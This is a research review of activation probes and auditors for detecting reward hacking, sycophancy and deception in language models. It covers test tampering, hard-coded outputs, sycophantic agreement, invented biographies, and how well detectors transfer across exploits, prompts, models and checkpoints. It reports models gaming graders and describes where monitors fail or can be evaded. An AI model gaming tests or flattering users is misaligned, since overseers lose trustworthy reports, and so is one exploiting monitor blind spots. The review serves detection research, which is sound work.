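A probe can also score low because the test is flawed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, defined as systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply began "I snap to attention" and went on to describe the agent's calm expression, which suggests that the model was writing fiction. If so, a deception probe might be right not to flag the reply, although the benchmark would count this as a miss.

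Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from a conditioned response, such as a dog whining at the door because whining has got it let out before. Their machine learning example is a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor or simply acquired a habit.

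Coding hacks are much easier to label than deception, since researchers can usually tell whether a program overwrites a test by reading and running it. Labeling becomes difficult again when they want to know whether the model knows it is cheating. The model that used an always-equal object early in training, for example, did so out of habit and mistook it for a correct solution.

### A deception probe on coding hacks

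In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the model can pass by redefining the function that tests its solution so that the function checks only a few easy cases or none at all. This is closer to deception than many hacks are, because the code looks like a test. A deception probe should therefore detect it relatively well, although the deception direction built from pairs of sentences responded only modestly to a similar exploit in two other models.

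The probe has a respectable AUROC of 0.84, but it performs much worse when used to flag responses at a fixed threshold. Wong and colleagues chose three thresholds using the deception data, each with a different false positive rate, and applied them to coding responses.

| False alarms allowed on the deception data | Hacks caught | Other coding responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% |
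| 5% | 51% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% |

At METR's hacking rate of 0.7%, 10,000 runs would include 70 hacks. The strictest threshold would catch about 9 of them and falsely flag about 79 other runs. The loosest threshold catches most hacks but also flags two-fifths of the runs without hacks.

The 0.84 does not cleanly measure how much deception and reward hacking have in common, because the probe is nonlinear and two of its four training sources are about sycophancy. It also comes from a single model. But it was measured directly on real reward hacks, unlike the high scores on sleeper agents and insider trading.

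### Flattery, false agreement and sincere agreement

Sycophancy is a reward hack whenever a grader rewards agreement, so it may be a better match. But the term covers several behaviours, and a probe for one may not detect another.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Suppose a model answers 6 when asked neutrally what 18 − 12 is. Agreeing with a user is then sycophantic if the user says 5 and genuine if the user says 6. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is praise, whatever answer the model gives.

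In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the difference-of-means directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (cosine similarity of about 0.99), so at that stage the model seems to represent only that it is agreeing. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

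The directions also had separate effects on behaviour. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the rates of the other two behaviours changed by about 1 point. On harder questions based on common misconceptions, the effects were weaker but still fairly selective.

A direction for false statements could explain part of this more simply. Among answers that agree with the user, the sycophantic ones are exactly the false ones, so such a direction would separate sycophantic from genuine agreement even if the model represented nothing about deferring to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation between sycophancy and honesty open.

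#### Does the model notice the user's mistake?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models use the same machinery to detect a false statement whether a user believes it or it is presented by itself. Pandey studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The heads that responded most strongly in each setting were largely the same, with a median overlap of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. A probe direction transferred between the two settings in Gemma with an AUROC of 0.83.

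This is good evidence that models often register an error that they go on to endorse, but it does not provide a detector for sycophantic answers. Pandey built the sycophancy direction by comparing activations at the last token before the model's reply, between prompts where the user was wrong and prompts where the user was right. A probe like this should fire whenever the user is wrong, even if the model then corrects them.

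Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, labeled examples by what the model did. They asked Gemma-3-4B a question, expressed doubt about its answer, and recorded whether it abandoned a correct one. A linear probe on the residual stream distinguished the two outcomes with 99.6% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from visible text, since in their example of the model giving in, it starts by telling the user they were right to question it. They found only limited overlap between their directions and earlier ones for truthfulness. This result and Pandey's can both be right, because the same attention heads can write different directions. Pandey found this for contested opinions, where agreement used many of the shared heads but a nearly perpendicular direction.

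#### Facts and opinions

Whether one probe can detect several kinds of sycophancy depends on the model and the training data. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on conversations in which a model first resisted a user's claim and then either gave in or held firm. Some claims were factual errors and others were opinions. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

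| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A probe for one kind largely works for the other in Gemma but mostly fails in Llama, where the two difference-of-means directions are almost perpendicular. Yet even in Llama, a single linear probe trained on both kinds does as well as the two specialised probes.

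A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy can miss another kind even when a single probe could detect both. Suppose giving in on a fact moves the activations along (1, 0) and giving in on an opinion moves them along (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) misses the second behaviour completely, but one with weights (1, 1) detects both. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the two behaviours need separate probes.

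Results were similarly uneven in a broader test. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.2-3B using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. The deception datasets showed no such pattern.

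They improved many of the weak transfers by restricting the probes to three directions. To find these directions, they had the model answer questions as various characters, such as a flatterer, a blunt adviser or a whistleblower, and took the three along which the characters' activations varied most. The restricted probes usually transferred better, though they were sometimes less accurate on their own dataset. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 responses each, so the individual scores are rough.

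### Agreeable doctors and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues' other two environments show how these probes perform when training rewards sycophancy or fabrication. The medical-chat prompts come from a website where patients ask physicians questions. During training, each prompt ends with a leading question whose suggested answer is correct half the time. For example, one patient asks which everyday habits damage teeth, and the incorrect version of the prompt suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. A response counts as a hack if it agrees with an incorrect suggestion. As training continued, the model also used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although it was not directly rewarded for them.

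The sycophancy probe was trained on responses that a model wrote when instructed to adopt a sycophantic persona. Before using the probe in training, Wong and colleagues tested it on 920 medical responses, where its AUROC was 0.65. The probe trained on the environment's own hacks had scored 0.911. At a threshold loose enough to catch 75% of the hacks, the sycophancy probe also flagged 48% of the other responses. At a stricter threshold, it caught 18% of the hacks and flagged 10% of the other responses.

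The distinction between kinds of sycophancy may explain some of this. A sycophantic persona presumably flatters as well as agrees, so the probe could have learned to detect a warm tone. It would then give high scores to kind, correct answers and to agreement with correct suggestions. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could compare responses that agree with correct and incorrect suggestions in equally flattering language.

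In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. The intended reward gives equal weight to the number of factual claims, the share that are correct, and the quality of the writing, with a penalty for overly simple prose. The loophole doubles the weight on the number of claims. The prompt doesn't mention this, so the model can learn it only from its rewards. During training, its average score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

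To detect these hacks, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on an existing dataset of hallucinations, which are false details that a model makes up. It scored 0.68 on 1,392 biographies, compared with 0.918 for the probe trained on the environment's own hacks. At the thresholds they used, the hallucination probe caught 62 to 68% of the hacks in the test set, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became established during training.

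The labels make this a difficult test for a hallucination probe. A biography counts as a hack if its detail score is above 0.7, which takes at least 11 claims, and the checker can support fewer than a fifth of those claims. Even when Wong and colleagues trained the model without the loophole, the checker supported only about half its claims. Many honest attempts therefore appear to contain invented details, and a probe that correctly detected every invention would flag them too. The checker also sees only the opening of the person's Wikipedia article, so some claims it counts as unsupported may be true.

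The model may also invent a plausible date or award without representing it as false. The invention would then not be a lie, and a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

### Reading the reward model instead

When developers train a model on human preferences, they usually score its responses with a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A monitor can also read the activations of this network instead of those of the model in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the PRIME study, takes this approach.

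Their detector, the auditor, is a small neural network that reads the reward model's final internal layer and estimates whether a response is genuinely good. They trained it against a "hacker", a language model that earns reward for high scores and for fooling the auditor. Since some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, they selected likely exploits with the score

S = (1 − C) · G.

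G measures how far the reward for the hacker's response exceeds that of a response people preferred. C is the cosine similarity between the change in the reward model's activations from a rejected response to the preferred one and the change from the same rejected response to the hacker's. Suppose the rejected, preferred and hacker's responses receive rewards of 1, 3 and 5, so that G = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. If the two changes point in the same direction, then C = 1 and S = 0, and the hacker's response looks like a real improvement. If they are perpendicular, then C = 0 and S = 1, and it looks like an exploit.

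In later training, Beigi and colleagues reduced the reward for any response the auditor rated as suspect. With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of sycophancy from 67.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 36.4%, and the rate at which the model gamed coding tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. The share of problems solved on held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%.

The auditor clearly helped, but these figures measure the trained model's behaviour, not how accurately the auditor separates hacks from honest responses. The auditor's training labels depend on the geometry of the reward model's activations, so an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style could be labelled an exploit. The genuine examples come from a preference dataset and the exploits come from the hacker, so the auditor could also do well partly by recognising where a response came from.

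Even a perfect auditor of the reward model would not reveal what the trained model represents. The reward model's activations might show that length was inflating the score, but a model that writes long answers because they scored well need not represent length as a trick. The method also needs a grader with activations, so it cannot be applied to an ordinary test script.

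## Transfer to new exploits, tasks and prompts

Fixing the known flaws in a grader doesn't necessarily stop a model from hacking. Beigi and colleagues copied their coding model when about 40% of its answers were hacks, then continued training with two of the three exploits closed. Sixty steps later, 49 to 61% of its answers used the remaining exploit, depending on which one it was. A probe trained before such a change would have to detect hacks that were rare or missing in its training data.

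Jiang and colleagues tested how far a probe transfers beyond its training data. The table lists their tests in order of distance from that data. It gives within-problem AUROC for MultiMax, which averages the eight highest token scores, and for the attention head, which learns how much weight to give each token. All activations come from Qwen3-8B.

| What is new in the test | MultiMax | Attention head |
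|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| Problems and prompt (read-only tests) | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| Problems and prompt (editable tests) | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Problems and kind of hack | 0.959 | 0.671 |
| Problems, prompt, task format and author of the code | 0.634 | 0.917 |

The two readers perform about equally well when the kind of hack stays the same. When it changes, one always does much worse than the other, but which one does worse varies.

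### New prompts

Activations depend on the prompt, so a probe trained under one set of instructions could fail under another. The HackTrace training prompts include an instruction to pass the tests by any means. When Jiang and colleagues removed this wording and applied six probes without retraining them, AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00.

The result for editable tests is more reliable because it includes 593 shortcuts on 141 problems, while the read-only version includes only 37 on ten problems. In 28 of these 37, the model added branches for the visible inputs to otherwise general code, whereas with the permissive prompt it more often just printed the expected outputs. The probes also worked on this slightly different, less blatant mix, but 37 examples are too few to establish much.

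Changing the prompt can also shift the probe scores of honest work, which matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold. On read-only tests, the average honest score shifted by at most 0.15 standard deviations for the three probes that read activations while the model writes. It shifted by about 0.8 standard deviations for two of the three probes that need another pass through the model.

The neutral prompt still tells the model that its goal is to make the tests pass, but it doesn't say how or forbid shortcuts. These results don't cover models that hack against explicit instructions, which might represent the hack differently.

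### New exploits in the same environment

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer between exploits by retraining MultiMax with one family of hacks removed from its positive examples. The families are test tampering, hard-coding (printing the expected outputs) and special-casing (branching on the visible inputs). The table gives within-problem AUROC on new problems, and bold marks the families left out of training.

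| Hacks in the training data | Test tampering | Hard-coding | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| All except test tampering | **0.764** | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All except hard-coding | 0.967 | **0.992** | 0.999 |
| All except special-casing | 0.972 | 0.998 | **0.999** |
| Read-only tests only | **0.818** | 0.991 | 1.000 |

The scores of 0.992 and 0.999 may overstate transfer because hard-coding and special-casing are similar. Both tailor the solution to the visible test cases, and each family stayed in the training data when the other was removed. Nearly all read-only cheats also contain a comment naming the shortcut. A probe could therefore do well on the missing family by detecting signs it had learned from the other.

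Test tampering is much less like the other two. A probe trained without examples of it wrongly ranks an honest trajectory above a tampered one in about 24% of comparisons, up from 3% when those examples are included. Chance would be 50%, so some of what the probe learns from cheating in the solution carries over to cheating in the tests.

Oddly, the probe trained only on read-only tests detects tampering better than the one trained on both settings with tampering examples removed. This may be because 98% of the hacks on editable tests are tampering, so removing them leaves almost only honest examples from that setting. The probe may then learn to associate a test file in the answer with honest work.

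Transfer in the opposite direction depends heavily on the reader. Jiang and colleagues trained five readers on editable tests alone and tested them on read-only ones, where the model can cheat only in its solution. MultiMax scored 0.959, the plain average 0.785, the best 32-token window 0.770, the attention head 0.671 and the last token 0.592. The readers differ only in how they combine token scores and in their weights, which each reader learned under its own rule.

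The attention head may do badly because it learns which tokens to weight as well as what to detect in them. If most of the hacks in its training data are in the test file, it could learn to put its weight on that file's tokens, which read-only answers are unlikely to contain. MultiMax does not learn a separate weighting, so it can respond to a suspicious token anywhere. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not examine where the attention head put its weight.

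With read-only examples added to the training data, all five readers score at least 0.995 on read-only tests and lose at most 0.016 on editable ones. For known types of hack, collecting examples of each type is therefore better than relying on transfer.

#### Exploits nobody trained the monitor on

RET, the monitor built by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, provides limited evidence about unlisted exploits. Its synthetic training text covered only the environment's three known exploits. In three of its 14 false alarms, the monitored model had proposed a different trick, returning the same answer every time.

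RET flagged all three responses, but its scores were highest in the wrong passages, where the model later explained its fallback answer, called it a placeholder or admitted that it would fail. The monitor may therefore be responding partly to talk of giving up on the task. The examples come from responses that RET flagged, so they can't show how many similar tricks it missed.

#### Assessing an unfamiliar exploit

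Beigi and colleagues also held out families of exploits when they tested the PRIME directions, which they apply to the model's activations while it assesses a finished program.

| Component | Ordinary held-out test | Held-out exploit families |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Proxy recognition | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Exploit reasoning | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Each component loses only 0.04, much less than the HackTrace probe lost on test tampering. But the task is also more uniform. The model gets the same questions about every program, and good explanations of the exit trick and the equality trick have a lot in common, since both tricks would pass the tests without doing the task. The small loss is evidence that the model's assessments of different exploits have a similar internal form, but weaker evidence that a probe would detect an unfamiliar exploit while the model was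 writing it.

### A different coding environment

The most demanding evaluation by Jiang and colleagues uses MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The model writes a single function in one turn. The prompt includes one test and does not encourage cheating. The other tests are hidden, and there is no test file to edit.

Qwen3-8B did not learn to cheat in this environment, so the experimenters used code written by Qwen3.5-4B, which did. They ran 1,894 of its shortcuts and 2,206 honest solutions through Qwen3-8B and applied the HackTrace probes to the activations without retraining. The attention head scored 0.917 and MultiMax scored 0.634.

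In cross-validation on the HackTrace training problems, MultiMax scored 0.986 and attention scored 0.975, so MultiMax became the main probe. The ranking reversed on MBPP, so a developer who chose a probe by its cross-validation score would have picked the worse one.

Jiang and colleagues describe how MultiMax failed but do not really explain why. Its average score was 0.018 for shortcuts and 0.001 for honest solutions, so any ordinary threshold would classify both as honest. Compressing the scores would not by itself lower AUROC, so their ranking must also have become unreliable.

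The length of the cheat might be part of the reason. MultiMax always averages eight tokens, but a function that returns a fixed number may have only a few tokens that reveal the cheat. Suppose three such tokens score 6 and the next five score −4. The average is (18 − 20)/8 = −0.25, which makes the cheat look slightly honest. An attention head that put nearly all its weight on the first three tokens would give a score close to 6. The environment also slightly penalised longer code, which would favour short cheats. Comparing scores across functions of different lengths would test this explanation.

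The attention head's higher score on MBPP is easier to explain, because the two scores come from versions trained on different data. The version that scored 0.671 on read-only tests had trained only on editable ones, while the version that scored 0.917 on MBPP had trained on both. The second version had already learned from thousands of programs that cheat in the solution, the only kind of cheating MBPP allows. Attention may transfer well after training on such examples, but this doesn't explain why MultiMax, trained on the same data, transferred badly.

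The 0.917 could also somewhat overstate how well the probe detects shortcuts. Every honest solution in the evaluation passes all the hidden tests, so the probe never has to distinguish a shortcut from an honest attempt that fails. The shortcuts and the honest solutions also come from different versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The probes could not have learned this difference in training, but it could still have helped or hurt them by accident.

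A probe can fail in a new environment even if the behaviour stays the same. For example, the Gemini probes for cyberattack requests failed in very different ways when the prompts became much longer.

### Text by another author

The MBPP code had a different author, but everything else differed too, so MBPP can't show how much the author matters. The question matters because a developer with no examples of a model's own hacks may have to train a probe on another model's hacks.

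The same text would produce the same activations whoever wrote it, so a change of author matters only because it changes the text. Another model may plan its hacks in different words, explain them more fully or use unusual code, and a probe can come to depend on such habits.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared four monitors and found that those trained on Claude's text did about as well as those trained on the later model's own text.

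The conditions favoured transfer because Claude received the same instructions as the monitored model, so its text may have been unusually similar to that model's. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that transfer depends on the behaviour and the context, citing *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* by Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025), among other work.

A new exploit seems to hurt the detection of reward hacking more than a new author does. Changing the author did not measurably lower RET's score, while holding out test tampering lowered MultiMax's by 0.15 to 0.20, even though Qwen3-8B wrote all the text. The comparison is loose, because the two results come from different models and readers.

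### Between coding and other tasks

No one appears to have published a test of whether a linear probe trained on a model's coding hacks detects its hacks on other tasks, or the reverse. This is the most important gap in the evidence on transfer, since a probe for cheating in general should pass such a test.

The nearest result comes from Beigi and colleagues, who trained a reward-model auditor on one kind of hack and tested it on others. AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and length bias, in which a model pads its answers because longer ones score better. It was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from code hacks. An auditor both trained and tested on code hacks reached 0.84.

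Coding hacks thus look quite different from other hacks inside a reward model, though they may not look as different inside the model that commits them. In the same study, the behaviour itself spread between coding and sycophancy, even though an auditor for one could barely detect the other. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

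There is better evidence of transfer from non-coding text to coding, but the hacks tested were not the model's own. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that a shortcut direction built from everyday sentences worked much better on coding hacks than directions for deception and evaluation awareness did. Each of the three directions had correctly classified all 20 of its held-out sentence pairs, so perfect accuracy on familiar material didn't predict which direction would transfer.

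#### Cheating on writing tasks

Non-coding hacks can also share a direction. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026), a study mainly about uncertainty, used 100 pairs of responses from School of Reward Hacks. In one pair, the task is to explain photosynthesis, and a language model grades the explanation for clarity. The honest response explains it simply, while the hack is more technical and adds that it deserves a high score for clarity. The pairs cover 33 methods of gaming the grader, including stuffing in keywords and inventing citations.

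They built a linear reader in four steps:

1. They ran the responses through a model and computed the average difference between hacked and honest ones at the final token.
2. They used the J-lens to find the 15 words most closely associated with that difference.
3. They turned those words back into directions in the activations, averaged them, and subtracted the average direction for 1,000 common English words.
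4. They scored each response by its position along the result.

Researchers tested transfer by leaving out one cheating method at a time, rebuilding the direction from the others, and testing it on the omitted method. The AUROC was 0.928 for Gemma 4, 0.969 for Qwen3.5 and 0.914 for Magistral 1.1. Response length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.60, so length explains little of the direction's performance.

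Although this single direction detects unfamiliar methods well, Braun and colleagues conclude that it responds to absurdity and pretence rather than an intention to cheat. The words associated with it included "ironically" and "bizarre" for Gemma, "joke" and "fake" for Magistral, and "grotesque" for Qwen. The direction worked best on hacks that read as absurd, such as strings of jargon or pleas to the judge, and worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness. The models had also not written the responses, so they had not chosen to cheat.

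### One direction or several?

If all hacks moved a model's activations in the same direction, a probe trained on one exploit would detect the rest. If each exploit had its own direction, the probe would need examples of every one. A simple model covers both possibilities. Suppose exploit k shifts the average activation by

vₖ = c + eₖ,

where c is common to all exploits, eₖ is specific to one, and these parts are all perpendicular. A difference-of-means probe trained on exploit A has weights w = c + e_A. A hack of type A raises its score by ‖c‖² + ‖e_A‖², but a hack of type B raises it by only ‖c‖². The share of the signal that survives the change of exploit is therefore

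‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖e_A‖²).

The HackTrace results allow a rough estimate of this share. If the scores of hacks and honest answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between their means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

- For test tampering, AUROC falls from 0.968 to 0.764 when the probe has no examples of it. The distance d falls from about 2.6 to 1.0, so roughly 40% of the separation survives.
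- For hard-coding, AUROC falls from 0.996 to 0.992. The distance d falls from about 3.8 to 3.4, so roughly 90% survives.

MultiMax is not a difference-of-means probe and its scores may not be normal, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, they fit neither extreme, since different ways of cheating in the solution seem to have nearly the same direction, while tampering with the tests seems to share less than half of that direction.

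Even this modest conclusion depends on the reader. With the same training data and activations, transfer from editable to read-only tests ranged from 0.592 to 0.959 across readers. A researcher might have concluded that the two kinds of hack had almost nothing in common after trying only the last-token reader, or that they were nearly the same after trying only MultiMax. Poor transfer can result from an unsuitable reader, so good transfer is more informative than poor transfer.

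Good transfer doesn't establish what the common part c represents. In HackTrace it could be copied test outputs or comments about shortcuts, and on writing tasks it seems to be absurdity. It could also be a condition that tends to come before cheating. Activation along the task-badness direction of Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rose before Qwen cheated, then fell to nearly its level on solvable tasks. Activation along a direction like this might rise before many different exploits and still be a poor way to detect an exploit that is already finished.

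There is also evidence that models represent particular exploits separately, in addition to having a signal that different hacks share. When Beigi and colleagues left only one exploit open, the model's answers to questions about it improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began to use it more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that even an encoder trained without behavioural labels had separate clusters for reasoning about equality tricks and exit tricks, though it put both in one group at a coarser level. When they trained another encoder with a label for each exploit, the two tricks formed separate groups, but detection hardly changed, with a token AUROC of 0.994 compared with 0.995 for a single hacking label.

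Different exploits most likely correspond to related directions, which overlap more when the exploits are more similar. A single linear probe can still detect several exploits if it is trained on all of them, as with mixed training on HackTrace. Exploits that resemble nothing in the training data are harder to detect.

A more direct test would be to find a separate direction for each exploit in one model and measure the angles between them. Removing the directions one at a time would show whether each removal suppresses only the matching exploit or others too. Including a few hacks from outside coding would also fill the largest gap in the transfer results.

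## Transfer across model sizes, families and training checkpoints

Most of the tests with new exploits and tasks used the same model throughout, but developers replace their models with larger ones, switch to other families and keep training the models they have. After such a change, a developer can collect labelled hacks from the new model and train a new probe, which works if hacks are linearly separable there too. The old probe works only if the new model also represents hacks in the same direction as the old one. This is a much stronger condition, so good results from newly trained probes are weak evidence that an old probe would still work.

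### Why a probe does not fit another model

A probe assigns a weight to each entry of an activation, so it depends on what each entry means in one particular model. A probe for GPT-OSS-20B cannot be applied to Qwen3-8B, because their activations have different lengths (2,880 and 4,096 entries). A Qwen3-8B probe can be applied to Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations also have 4,096 entries, but the result would not be meaningful, because the two models started from different random weights and nothing in their training ties the 17th entry of one to the 17th entry of the other.

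The choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary even within a model. Suppose an engineer rotates every activation h to Qh and changes each matrix W that reads it to WQᵀ. Then

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh,

so the later layers receive the same inputs as before and the model writes the same text. But a probe with weights w now computes w·Qh instead of w·h. Take the four answers from the first worked example of a probe, with hacks at (3, 1) and (5, 3), honest answers at (1, 2) and (1, 0), and a probe with w = (3, 1) and b = −9. A quarter turn sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x).

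- The hacks move to (−1, 3) and (−3, 5), where the old probe gives them −9 and −13.
- The honest answers move to (−2, 1) and (0, 1), where it gives them −14 and −8.

The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, although the activations contain the same information. Rotating the probe's weights to (−1, 3) restores the original scores.

To reuse a probe on a new model, a developer needs a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, which in practice is not an exact rotation. One option is to run the same texts through both models, fit a matrix A that approximately maps the new activations h′ to the old ones, and apply the old probe to Ah′.

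Another way is to have the old model read the new model's text. Jiang and colleagues did this by running Qwen3.5-4B's code through Qwen3-8B, and the results depended heavily on which model read the code. The method requires an extra pass, and the probe has access only to Qwen3-8B's representation of the code. If Qwen3.5-4B's activations encoded a flaw in the grader and Qwen3-8B's did not, the probe would miss that information.

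### New probes for larger models

Jiang and colleagues also trained a MultiMax probe for Qwen3-14B. They collected 8,960 of the model's trajectories on read-only tests and labelled all of them with GPT-5.4. The probe used activations from layers 20 and 27 of the model's 40, about the same relative depth as the layers they had used in Qwen3-8B. Its AUROC on held-out data was 1.00.

This result is encouraging for monitoring larger models, but it can't show that hacks become easier to detect as models grow, because the probe for Qwen3-8B was already almost perfect on read-only tests. A harder test, such as detecting hacks in unfinished answers, would be more informative.

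Beigi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes by their behaviour, not their activations. They trained the models against the same exploitable tests and measured Φ, the share of known hacks that a model can explain fully when asked.

| Parameters | Φ at the end of training | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

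Most of the increase comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The increase from 7 to 14 billion may be smaller than it looks, because the table seems to compare a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, with an instruction-tuned one. Its 7-billion figure of 0.62 matches the base model's score, while its 14-billion figures match those of the instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. The instruction-tuned 7-billion model scored 0.74, much closer to the 14-billion model's 0.78.

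A probe could still detect the smallest model's hacks despite its low Φ. One worked almost perfectly on the even smaller model that copied answers to arithmetic problems, though those hacks were obvious from the text. But a probe for whether the model *recognises* a hack would have little to detect in a model that can explain only a tenth of the hacks it sees.

Larger models might also have directions that apply more widely. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for two kinds of statement agreed only in the larger of two models. If something similar happened with exploits, a probe trained on hard-coded answers would transfer better to tampering with tests in a larger model. One could check this by repeating Jiang and colleagues' experiment with held-out exploits on models of several sizes.

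For frontier models, the most relevant evidence from activations is the measurements of grader awareness in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. These measurements suggest that directions related to hacking can be found in frontier models without labelled hacks. They do not give a detection rate for reward hacks, because a model can be aware of a grader and still do the task honestly.

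### New probes for other families

Jiang and colleagues repeated their detection study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size as Qwen3-8B but comes from a different developer. They used the same problems, prompt and labelling procedure, but trained new probes on Llama's activations. The repeat covers only editable tests, so the fairest comparison is with the Qwen probes they trained on editable tests alone. The table gives within-problem AUROC for attempted hacks.

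| Probe | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 0.990 | 0.939 |
| MultiMax | 0.980 | 0.920 |
| Highest average over 32 tokens | 0.974 | 0.894 |
| Honesty question after the files | 0.992 | 0.916 |

All four probes are good detectors for Llama, but each does worse than its Qwen counterpart. A classifier that used 22 features of Llama's files reached 0.995 with the same labels, so label errors can't explain much of the gap, and the probes missed some of the evidence in the text.

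A shortage of examples is a more plausible reason, but probably not the whole one. Llama's training set had 9,000 trajectories, including about 2,700 hacks, while Qwen's had more than 56,000, including about 11,000 hacks. Yet when Jiang and colleagues cut the Qwen training hacks to 294, linear probes still scored 0.94, as high as Llama's best probe. Many of Llama's hacks were also rewrites of the test file that were cut off at the 600-token limit. A half-written test file may be hard to distinguish from the start of an honest one, at least for a probe that works token by token.

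The behaviour itself differs less between families. Beigi and colleagues trained base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families. These models ended training with Φ between 0.60 and 0.65 and hacking rates of 45 to 50%. Instruction tuning raised Φ in every family, most of all in Llama, where it reached 0.82. The instruction-tuned Llama could explain more of the hacks than the other instruction-tuned models could, but it used them less often, hacking only 48% of the time. A probe that perfectly detected knowledge of the hacks would therefore raise more false alarms on Llama than on the others, unless the developer chose a separate threshold for each model.

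Directions with similar scores in different model families can also differ in meaning. In *U-Space*, the direction for gaming writing tasks worked well in three families, but the words associated with it differed between families. These words come from each model's own vocabulary and are only a rough guide to a direction's meaning. Still, a developer who validates a probe in one family should validate it again after retraining it for another.

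### Old probes after reinforcement learning

A probe transfers much more easily to a later checkpoint of the same model than to an unrelated model. Further training starts from the existing weights and usually changes them gradually, whereas an unrelated model starts from a different random initialization and so represents information in different coordinates. Further training still changes both the text the model writes and the activations it computes from any given text, and either change could make an old probe fail.

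#### Comparing directions

The simplest way to isolate the change in activations is to build a concept's direction separately at two checkpoints and measure the angle between the results. *From Rebound to Remedy* does this for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. It compares the original model with two trained versions, one trained on coding problems without access to the tests and one that had learned to rewrite the tests. For every concept, the directions from both trained versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, so learning to hack had barely changed the shortcut direction.

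A cosine of 0.99 is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the old direction works as well as a new one. It corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the old direction is

w = 0.99u + 0.14p,

where u is the new direction and p is some direction perpendicular to it. Suppose the average hack and the average honest answer differ by 2 standard deviations along u and not at all along p. If activations vary ten times as much along p as along u, the old probe picks up a lot of noise:

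- The difference between the averages shrinks slightly, from 2 to 1.98.
- The standard deviation of the scores grows from 1 to √(0.99² + 1.41²) ≈ 1.72.
- The separation is now 1.98/1.72 ≈ 1.15 standard deviations, and for normally distributed scores the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

This is close to a worst case, since it puts the whole error along a very noisy direction. The cosine is also limited as evidence because all the directions came from the same sentence pairs. An accidental difference in the pairs' wording would appear at every checkpoint and help keep the cosine high. The AUC of 0.970 for separating hacking rollouts is therefore better evidence than the cosine that the direction is useful.

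#### Rereading the same responses

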